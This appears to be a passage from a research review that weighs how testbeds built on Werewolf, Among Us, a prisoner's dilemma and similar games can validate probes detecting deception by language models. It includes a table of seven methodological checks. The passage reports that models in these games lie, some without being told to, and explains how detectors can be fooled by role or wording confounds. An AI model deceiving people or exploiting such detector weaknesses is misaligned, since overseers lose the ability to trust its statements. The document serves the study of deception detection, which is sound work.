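How strict a testbed has to be depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish using a detector as one of several auditing tools from using it to support confident claims about what a model believes. An auditing tool can be useful even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as evasive wording, but supporting a claim about belief requires ruling out such confounds.

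Labels are the first thing to check. *WOLF* (2025) reports that earlier tests built on Werewolf and similar games recorded who won and who was eliminated, but not which statements were lies. Text baselines matter just as much, and *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Chinese Werewolf, offers a useful example. It tests which features of a statement's wording are still associated with deception after restricting the comparison to certain roles and adjusting for the speaking model and text length. A probe should be compared with a text classifier under the same restrictions.

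The table applies seven checks to the testbeds in this section.

| Check | Among Us | Prisoner's dilemma | Secret Agenda | Games in FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does each statement have its own label? | Yes, but it closely follows the role | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do players in the same role both lie and tell the truth? | Impostors do, crewmates rarely | Yes, but with only 25 sincere cases in the test | Every player has the same role | Yes, partly through added instructions |
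| Do models lie without an instruction to deceive? | The role calls for it | No | Yes | Yes in the negotiation, partly in the others |
| Is there a baseline that uses the same text? | Not in the main results | Yes | No | Not for the games separately |
| Do the activations come from the moment of the false statement? | Yes, but the best test omits the speaker's context | No, from the later move | Yes | Yes |
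| Does changing the activations change the lying? | No | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Does a detector trained on the game work outside it? | On instructed dishonesty | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested separately |

Better labels, matched roles and a text baseline are the easier checks, because they need only more careful use of existing records. Without them, a study can't distinguish lying from playing a role or speaking in a certain style. A detector that passes these checks and works on new models outside the game could be useful for auditing even if steering fails. To claim that the detector has found the model's plan to deceive, a researcher also needs activations from before the plan is carried out, and an intervention that changes whether the model lies without changing the rest of its play.
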